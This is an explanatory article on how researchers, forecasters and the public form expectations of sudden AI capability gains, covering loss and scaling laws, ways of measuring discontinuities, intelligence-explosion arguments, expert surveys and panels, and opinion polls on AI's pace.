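# Expectations of sudden AI capability gains and the scientific understanding of AI systems

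## What counts as a sudden capability gain

A sudden capability gain is an improvement in what AI systems can do that comes faster than the earlier record suggested. Expectations of such gains affect decisions about when to test, restrict or release a system, because there may be no time to prepare for an ability that appears between two releases, as there would be if it grew steadily. But people who expect sudden gains often mean different things. Some mean that yearly progress will speed up, others mean a skill that only the largest models have, and some are remembering a time when a new system astonished them. Evidence for one of these may be irrelevant to the others.

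### Training, loss and benchmarks

Most of the systems discussed here are language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes them as machine-learning systems optimised to predict the next word in a sequence. A large model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software then compares those probabilities with the token that followed and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text.

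Developers call this stage pretraining. Afterwards they train the model further on example answers, or on tasks that reward success. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* treats this later training mainly as a way to draw out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. The later training produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can also wrap a model in a harness, which is code that prompts it repeatedly, runs tools for it and feeds back the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the combination an agentic model. A capability is something an AI system can do when properly prompted and equipped, whether or not anyone uses it for that. So a user who finds a better prompt for an old model has uncovered a capability without changing the model.

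Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training, so lower is better. If the model gave the token that came next a probability of p, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI calls this measure log-perplexity and tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's 2026 models have scored below 0.8. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to more than 45%. The loss cannot reach zero, because no one can predict every word of a text, and OpenAI does not know the lowest loss possible.

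A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and computing power. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from training runs they have already done. If α were 0.1, a model with ten times as many parameters would have a size term (A/N^α) about a fifth smaller, and another tenfold increase would take a fifth off what remained. The improvement is smooth, and each step costs ten times as much as the last. The formula holds for one way of training, however, and the methods keep improving. The research group Epoch AI, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimated that reaching a given level of capability takes around six times less computing power each year.

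Predicting loss is also easier than predicting abilities. OpenAI points out that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss.

Researchers mostly measure what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score is sometimes poor evidence of a capability. Kearns notes that the questions may have leaked into the training data, the answer key may contain mistakes, and a change as trivial as new names in an arithmetic problem can shift a score considerably. Once the best systems all score close to 100%, a benchmark also no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* gives this as the reason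 for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into one scale and requires at least four scores for each model. The units of that scale, like those of IQ, depend on modelling choices, so ten points near the top may not be the same amount of ability as ten points near the bottom.

### Five things called sudden

- Discontinuity: a gain well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate.
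- Emergence: the presence in larger models of an ability that smaller ones lack and that extrapolating from them did not predict.
- Abrupt learning: a sudden improvement within one training run after a long period of little change.
- Acceleration: a lasting rise in the rate of progress, as opposed to a single jump.
- Surprise: a gain that observers did not expect, whatever the data would have told them.

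Discontinuity and acceleration appear when capability is plotted against calendar time, emergence when it is plotted against model size, and abrupt learning when it is plotted against the steps of a single training run. Surprise depends on the observer and when they last checked. Each of the five can occur without the other four, as mostly hypothetical examples can show.

In one example of a discontinuity, a company announces a year ahead that it will spend ten times its usual budget on one model. The model performs well above the trend line, as everyone expected, and later models improve from that level at the old yearly rate. The company's smaller models have the same skills in weaker form, and the large model acquired them gradually during training.

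For emergence, suppose a laboratory trains models of five sizes in the same month. The four smaller ones fail at a kind of logic puzzle and show no sign of improving with size, yet the largest solves it, having picked up the skill gradually during training. A rival's system has been solving such puzzles for a year, so the record of the best available systems does not move, and nobody who follows the field is startled. (Researchers dispute how many reported cases of emergence result from the scoring rule.)

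Abrupt learning can be routine. A small network learning to add might guess at random for 20,000 training steps and then reach near-perfect accuracy within the next thousand. If networks of every size do the same, and the students who run the exercise each term know roughly when to expect it, the jump is neither emergent nor surprising, and it does not change the wider trend in AI.

Progress can accelerate without a sudden jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay that distinguishes discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress, uses the example of world GDP over the last 10,000 years, which fits a hyperbola. Growth along such a curve keeps getting faster but never leaps in a single year. An intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and compresses years of progress into months or less, would be an extreme acceleration but could still be continuous.

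Someone who tried OpenAI's o1-mini on its release in September 2024, and then no other model until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, would have encountered a 26-point gain on the Epoch index. The gain would have seemed sudden to that person, but anyone who had plotted the releases in between would have seen a steady climb. Both models lie within a point of the same straight line in Epoch AI's data.

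### Measuring a discontinuity

Of the five, discontinuity has the most exact measure:

size in years = (observed value − value the trend predicted for that date) ÷ yearly slope of the trend

Suppose an index rises 14 points a year and the trend predicts 160 for a certain day. If a system released that day scores 167, it is 7 points above the trend, or half a year ahead (7 ÷ 14 = 0.5).

The approach comes from the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a study of past inventions, works through a measure that had stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 a year, and reached 800 five years later. The trend predicted 610, so the discontinuity is (800 − 610) ÷ 2 = 95 years. AI Impacts recorded discontinuities of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred large. Nobody has followed modern language models for long enough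 to use such thresholds, and a lead of half a year is already of interest there. Where progress is exponential, the same formula works on the logarithm of the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* handles METR's time horizon in this way. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.)

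The arithmetic is simple, and most of the judgement goes into choosing the trend. AI Impacts separately assessed whether each apparent discontinuity was a clear departure from an established trend, because it is unsurprising for a point to miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, about two weeks ahead of Epoch AI's trend line, which gives 162.0. Fable 5 is included in the data used to fit the line, which brings the line slightly closer to its score. But the 90% range for a new record-setting model on that date was about 159 to 167, so even a lead of several months would have been within the ordinary scatter.

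Whether a gain looks sudden also depends on the test and the earlier system used for comparison. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, Fable 5 scored 88%, while Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.5 had scored below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The two models were released less than seven months apart. This was a very large gain on one test within one company's range of models, but part of it was Anthropic catching up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75%, and Opus 4.5 had started about four points below the trend on the merged index.

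A discontinuity is also hard to tell from the start of an acceleration. When o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, came out in September 2024, it scored about four points above the trend line for ordinary models, which was rising by 6 points a year. It was roughly eight months ahead of that line but still within its 90% range, though Epoch AI fitted the line partly to models released afterwards. At that point, o1-mini could have been a lucky release. But record scores have since risen by 14 points a year, so it was the start of an acceleration. By August 2025 GPT-5 was nearly two years ahead of the old line, and it would make little sense to call that a second, bigger jump. To handle such cases, AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one discontinuity but starts a new, faster one after two in a row.

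How to interpret OpenAI's pretraining loss figures is still open to debate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, attributes most of this acceleration to delayed progress. In gw's view, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and then two years of research produced results at once, with plenty of spare computing power available. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent automation.

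If gw is right, the steep stretch should flatten once the backlog is gone, and the apparent acceleration was a one-off gain. The comparison also depends on the starting period. thezvi notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the slow line mostly reflects that stall, and any recovery would look dramatic beside it. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact, but thezvi doubts this.

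A claim of a sudden capability gain has to specify a measure, because a break in one measure may not appear in others. GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch index, although their losses were similar. The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports METR's finding that the loss of OpenAI's models had broken its trend while two capability indexes had not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

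### When an expectation matches the science

The science supports an expectation of a sudden gain to the extent that a known process would produce the gain, researchers have measured that process in real systems, and their measurements let them predict when the gain will come. A forecast that meets none of these conditions may still come true, but no observations support it.

OpenAI's forecast meets some of these criteria better than others. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities once loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. The forecast is based on a known process, since pretraining that lowers loss has brought new abilities before, and OpenAI has measured the loss of 13 of its models. It is much weaker on timing. The model whose mathematical results surprised OpenAI's staff had a loss of about 0.76. Going from there to 0.70 would take less than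 five months at the rate since February 2026, but nearly three years at the rate before it. Pachocki also writes that he does not know what the new abilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

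## How researchers and forecasters reach their expectations

The expectation of a sudden leap began as an argument, decades before anyone had data on systems like today's. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine smarter than any human could design still smarter machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) described the idea in terms of returns, with an explosion happening if each round of effort spent on improving intelligence makes the next round more productive. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving further. Once AI supplies most of the effort, each improvement adds to that effort, and progress keeps accelerating unless the difficulty rises just as quickly.

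Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, replied that useful innovations are mostly small and come from many groups that copy or buy from one another, so a single project is unlikely to outgrow all the rest. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful AI system, someone will build a slightly weaker one, which will already be changing the economy. He expected world output to complete a doubling in four years before the first time it doubled in one year. World output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history.

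Yudkowsky and Christiano differ over whether there is a threshold at which a small improvement in an AI system greatly increases its power to improve further. Yudkowsky argued by analogy that there is. Humans have brains much like those of chimpanzees but vastly better technology, and the reaction in a nuclear pile goes from fading to runaway after a tiny increase in the number of neutrons each fission produces. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological skill, whereas AI developers work hard on whatever is useful and would pick up the easy gains early. An intelligence explosion does not require a threshold, however. The argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* does not depend on any jump in capabilities.

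### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The results were published in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey's questions about the explosion argument concern what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", or human-level AI, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

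Respondents read an argument that if AI systems did "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median respondent chose "even chance" (41% to 60%) for how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

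A respondent might accept every step of the argument and still think an explosion unlikely, because the argument starts from machines that already do nearly all research and says only that the loop "could" have this effect. That answer is therefore not a 50% forecast of an explosion. Two companion questions come closer to a forecast. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. For AI vastly better than humans in every profession, the medians were 10% and 60%. So the typical respondent thought that vastly superhuman AI would probably arrive within thirty years of human-level AI, but probably not within two.

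Grace's team had asked the same questions in 2016 and 2022:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI (all tasks) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Explosion argument broadly correct (median) | Even chance | Even chance | Even chance |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 / 30 years of human-level AI (median) | 20% / 80% | 20% / 80% | 20% / 80% |
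| AI vastly better than humans in every profession within 2 / 30 years of human-level AI (median) | 10% / 50% | 10% / 60% | 10% / 60% |

Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and researchers moved their forecast for human-level AI 13 years earlier, but their median forecasts for what would happen after human-level AI did not change. Those medians also resemble the results of a survey from 2012 and 2013, before modern language models existed, which Müller and Bostrom (2025) report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Its median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty. People tend to give round numbers, so these medians could hide small shifts. Even so, the stability suggests that researchers base their views about an intelligence explosion on the argument for it, which has hardly changed, rather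 than on how current systems behave.

Forecast dates depend on the wording of the question as well as on events. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two events should happen at about the same time. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers are 69 years apart. The occupations question followed several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

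The researchers also asked about timing in two ways. Some respondents gave the number of years until human-level AI had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing, and others gave the chance that it would exist after a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. The change in question doubled the estimate, so these forecasts cannot be very precise, although both versions produced earlier dates in 2023 than the combined forecast of 2022.

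Survey respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If each area continued at the same pace, the median one would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for all tasks, and far from the 93 years they gave for all occupations. Many may have extrapolated from their own field when they answered the question about tasks, but reasoned differently about occupations. 60% also thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their area, while 17% thought it had been faster in the first half.

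Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI might arrive, and the survey took a median of 16 minutes. Of the people invited, 15% took part. A check of public profiles suggested that researchers in industry were less likely to respond than others, which would skew the results if their views differed. However, Grace and colleagues found that most characteristics of this kind had little relation to the forecasts.

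All these answers predate the first reasoning models by about a year, and there seems to be no later round of the survey. AI Impacts, which runs it, had listed none on its blog by January 2026, only a reanalysis of the 2023 data and a Q&A about its methods.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys of this kind collect numbers but very few reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) instead interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight at conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics,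 and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Most had already thought about AI systems that do AI research, so the interviews are better evidence of how such people reason than of how common each view is.

The participants largely agreed about the near future. Seventeen described a similar sequence, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and eventually runs whole research projects. They disagreed about the path between these stages. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of incremental improvements. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Field and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to sort the transcripts into these positions. The split between company researchers and academics is suggestive at best because the groups were so small.

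Company researchers often cited what they had seen. A former company researcher said colleagues remembered the state of AI two and four years earlier, and all the arguments from those years that had "just turned out to be false". Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI and to a profession that rewards criticism. One professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", but saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

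Experience at AI companies or universities is not neutral evidence about AI progress. Some company participants said that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for AI companies, so agreement inside a company partly reflects who works there. Sceptics added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Academics also face pressure, and one said that a researcher who raises the subject risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

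Sixteen participants named constraints that might slow or change the path to autonomous AI research. Computing power came up in eleven interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad, since a model can easily generate ideas. One PhD student's reason was that models tend to reproduce what is typical in their training data, while most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable.

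The interviewers also asked what would change the participants' minds, and 22 of the 25 discussed possible evidence. Eight mentioned coding. A professor in China, for example, wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, which would be enough to rewrite much of PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. Five mentioned a single convincing demonstration, such as an AI system training a small language model almost unaided. Others wanted to measure how much faster researchers work with AI, or to test whether models can judge a new research idea outside the areas they were trained on. One participant's milestone was no longer having any understanding of how a model works.

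Nearly all these milestones would make an explosion look closer. The participants were much less clear about what would be evidence against one. A model could also pass most of the tests without showing that the feedback loop gets stronger with each round. For example, a system that trains a small model unaided might still run into the limits on computing power that eleven participants mentioned.

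### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

One-off surveys cannot show whether the same people change their minds. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also lists framing, anchoring and the selection of respondents as weaknesses. The Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel partly to deal with these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields, 60 superforecasters (people selected for unusually accurate past forecasts) and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute has also analysed about 1.7 million words of the forecasters' explanations for their answers.

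The latest timelines come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers questions asked in April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

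The date of 2050 is conditional, so combining it with the 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and moves even odds to some time between 2050 and 2065. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task, including physical ones, by 2047. The panel answered two and a half years later, after much further progress, about a target that leaves out physical work, and still gave a later date. Who answers and how the question is worded seem to affect forecasts more than the progress in AI between the two surveys did.

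Panelists revise their views, but slowly. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI systems to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

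Forecasters with incompatible views can give similar numbers, as their written explanations show. In late 2025 the panel forecast AI research, company values and data-centre construction for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar figures, but some panelists attributed high valuations and rapid building to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring companies far more revenue without more staff. These two groups would react to a fall in share prices in opposite ways. Averaging their forecasts hides this disagreement, so an agreed median is weak evidence that the panel agrees about the cause.

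One of the best-known results from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel needed correcting. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked experts what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the best match, then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), pointed out that the institute had reported a predicted share of votes as a probability.

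Two forecasters can both reasonably answer 23% while expecting different things. One is certain that progress by 2030 will be middling and that 23% of panelists will nevertheless call it rapid, so this forecaster thinks a panel majority for the rapid scenario is practically impossible. The other sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid, and otherwise expects none to do so. One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but by 2 December 2025 the institute had reworded the finding to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question does not have this ambiguity, because forecasters directly estimate the chance that a majority of the panel will agree.

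The post also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of freelance software jobs that take roughly eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. None of the scenarios had AI stagnating. Respondents who saw the slow scenario as the low end might have raised their estimates. The report's author replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. There was only one version of the question, so nobody can tell how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers.

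### Whether new evidence could settle the dispute

In a small pilot study in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested which evidence would change people's forecasts. They recruited eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would become three times faster before 2029, with two years bringing as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in effective compute, which combines more computing power with better methods. For example, if developers use twice the computing power and their new methods need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

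The median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The participants then forecast again, assuming that AI systems had outperformed human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. METR concludes that this observation would resolve most of the disagreement, though almost entirely by changing the superforecasters' minds. The experts' small change is strange, given how striking the result would be. They may have expected it already, or doubted that good performance on research projects would speed up the whole field. There were only eight experts, so one or two of them could also account for the median.

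Results on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks that take a person about a day, would have made less difference, because many participants already expected AI to beat humans on it by 2027. Experts and superforecasters remained furthest apart on how an acceleration would affect society. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a COVID-level disaster and a halving or doubling of global energy use within a year. Experts' medians were above 18% for every event, while superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to dampen the effects.

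Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, are more pessimistic about evidence. Their report describes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards highly automated AI research and very advanced systems, or slower progress and an early plateau. The two camps often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how research itself works.

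One view is that AI will automate a growing share of AI research, with each gain speeding up the next and bottlenecks being overcome as they appear. A more cautious view is that automation will grow in the same way, but capabilities will level off because each further advance will need so much more computing power and effort. Others apply Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to determine its overall speed. If AI writes code instantly but humans still have to choose research directions, the time they take to choose limits how fast research can go. Another view, called the "expanding pie," is that automating some tasks keeps revealing new ones that only humans can do.

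The same facts can fit more than one of these views. When AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while their opponents blamed poor software tools that they expected developers to fix soon. When AI automated more research tasks, people who expected fast progress thought the resulting speed-up would help automate the rest. Their opponents replied that the automated tasks were the easy ones, with clear instructions and results that are simple to check. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not resolve the dispute, and that it may be hard to detect or rule out an explosion in advance. The participants still broadly agreed that an explosion is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one.

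The METR pilot suggests that the problem is less severe than this, at least on the narrower question of acceleration, because one hypothetical result more than doubled the superforecasters' median forecast. The views also differ on one of CSET's indicators, which is whether human researchers keep finding new kinds of work to do as AI takes over the old ones. If they do, that would support the expanding-pie view, and if they run out of work, it would count against it.

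### Trends, experience and theory

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains his reasoning in unusual detail in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He gives a chance of about 60% that by the end of 2028 a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement, and 30% for 2027. His forecast is about full automation of AI research, which most versions of an intelligence explosion require but which would not guarantee one.

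Clark's evidence is mostly benchmark trends. On SWE-Bench, a test of real software repairs, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of research papers from their code, the best score rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in about fifteen months. METR's time horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. AI systems were weaker at fine-tuning other models, achieving about half the improvement that human researchers did.

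Clark's step from these trends to full automation depends on a view of how research works. He thinks AI has advanced mainly through laborious engineering, in which people make a system larger, find out what breaks, and repair it. If so, a system without original ideas could still improve its successors, though more slowly than a creative one. He gave 2027 a lower probability because he thought some creativity was necessary and, in the spring of 2026, had not yet seen AI supply it in a major way. Someone who thinks rare new ideas drive the field could accept all his benchmark figures and still reject his forecast. Clark does name a result that would count against him. If full automation has not happened by the end of 2028, he writes, the current approach to AI probably has some fundamental deficiency.

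Even forecasters who build quantitative models can give impressions as much weight as trends. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when AI will be able to take over coding. In early 2026, new measurements led two of its forecasters to shorten their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 months for one and 4.5 months for the other. One of them also cut his estimate of the length of task a system would have to manage before it could take over coding, from three years of human work to one. He said he did this because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

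Across these sources, people most often base their expectations on trends and personal experience. When participants in the 25 interviews named evidence that would change their views, they mentioned coding progress most often, and company researchers relied heavily on what they had seen at work. Analogies are common in the older arguments, and some sceptics still use them, comparing AI coding tools to spreadsheets or recalling earlier waves of hype. Many people also have a theory, usually about research, such as which tasks are hard, what is limited by computing power, or whether ideas or engineering matter more. Far fewer have a theory about how models learn. Two examples are the PhD student's point about typical ideas and a company researcher's remark that training data limits how far self-improvement can go.

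Researchers can estimate when a capability will arrive by extrapolating a trend, if they assume that the trend will continue. They can also explain a sudden gain by a threshold that models cross, but this doesn't give them a date. One company researcher in the interviews used both methods. For planning, this participant assumed that the time horizon would keep doubling every four months, so that 40-hour tasks were perhaps five doublings, or 20 months, away. The participant also believed in a "bootstrapping level", at which a model can judge its own answers well enough that human time no longer limits progress. Anyone can check the 20-month forecast against METR's measurements, but the participant gave no measurement that would show how far away the bootstrapping level is.

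## What the public expects

Pollsters rarely ask the public whether AI will advance in a leap. They usually ask whether AI is developing too fast, or whether people feel more concerned than excited about it. The answers do not show whether a person expects gradual or sudden progress. Someone may think AI is developing too fast because it improves a little every month and employers adopt each improvement at once, while someone else may expect a sudden leap and look forward to it. A few surveys come closer by including questions about what AI will be able to do by a certain year, but they do not include questions about a sudden leap.

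### Polls about pace and worry

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 US adults polled in late September 2026 thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. Another 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 points, so there is little doubt that most Americans think AI is developing too quickly.

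It is less clear what respondents mean by "too fast", because they have to supply the comparison themselves. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a science teacher who was frustrated that the government was not regulating AI companies, and a truck driver who pictured self-driving trucks running day and night. Steady progress could justify both worries, since someone with the teacher's worry might mean faster than lawmakers can respond, and someone with the driver's might mean faster than drivers can find other work.

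The wording and answer options of a poll also affect how worried people appear. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% of respondents chose it, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, and 9% said they were more excited than concerned.

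People's specific fears also have little to do with sudden capability gains. Anthropic (2026) published the first results of its Public Record, an online survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov ran in November and December 2025. The most common fears were job loss (64%), losing the ability to think for oneself (56%) and misinformation (52%). Respondents mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". All of the leading fears could come true through gradual improvement or wider use of existing systems.

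### Forecasts for 2030

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares what US adults and Anthropic staff expect from AI. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes its design. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult put the questions to 10,980 US adults, and Anthropic put most of the same questions to its staff, of whom 1,334 answered. One set of questions covered eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents said when they expected AI to be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it for that.

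TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian report on the study, adds figures for one of the harder tasks, which was to design, carry out and publish a scientific study. The two groups agreed about the present and diverged sharply about the future:

| Expectation | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already carry out and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
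| AI will be able to do this by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% (workers only) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (workers only) | Over half |

Among staff, the share who think AI can carry out a scientific study rises from a quarter to nine in ten in little more than a year. This shows that staff expect fast progress, but it is compatible with either steady or sudden gains. Suppose AI gets better at research by the same amount every month, nobody expects a jump in ability, and most staff agree on roughly when AI will match a professional. The share answering yes would still rise sharply around that date.

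Part of the gap is about whether AI will ever reach these abilities, rather than when. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of US adults thought AI would never manage it, according to TecnoAndroid, while no more than 2% of staff thought so about any task. An average date for the public would therefore leave out the many people who think AI will never reach these abilities.

The public figures are also less reliable than the sample size suggests. Morning Consult used an online panel that people choose to join, which leaves out adults who do not use the internet. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues excluded them. If the Nobel question fell within that range, the 39% who expected such a discovery were 31% to 34% of everyone asked. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish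 Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that when Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery was 44%. Chance alone would rarely produce a five-point change in samples this large, but one repeat cannot show whether opinion is changing or a slightly different mix of people took part.

Even the public's answers imply a major economic change. The researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to see how fast the US economy would grow in 2030 if that person were right. The median result was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for staff. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the study, gives 2.2% as the actual growth rate for the previous year. But respondents did not forecast these growth rates themselves, and many might reject the number the model derived from their answers.

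In the same report, the median staff member expected that by the end of 2030, AI would be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model. Whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how much the remaining 5% slows progress, as in the arguments about Amdahl's law.

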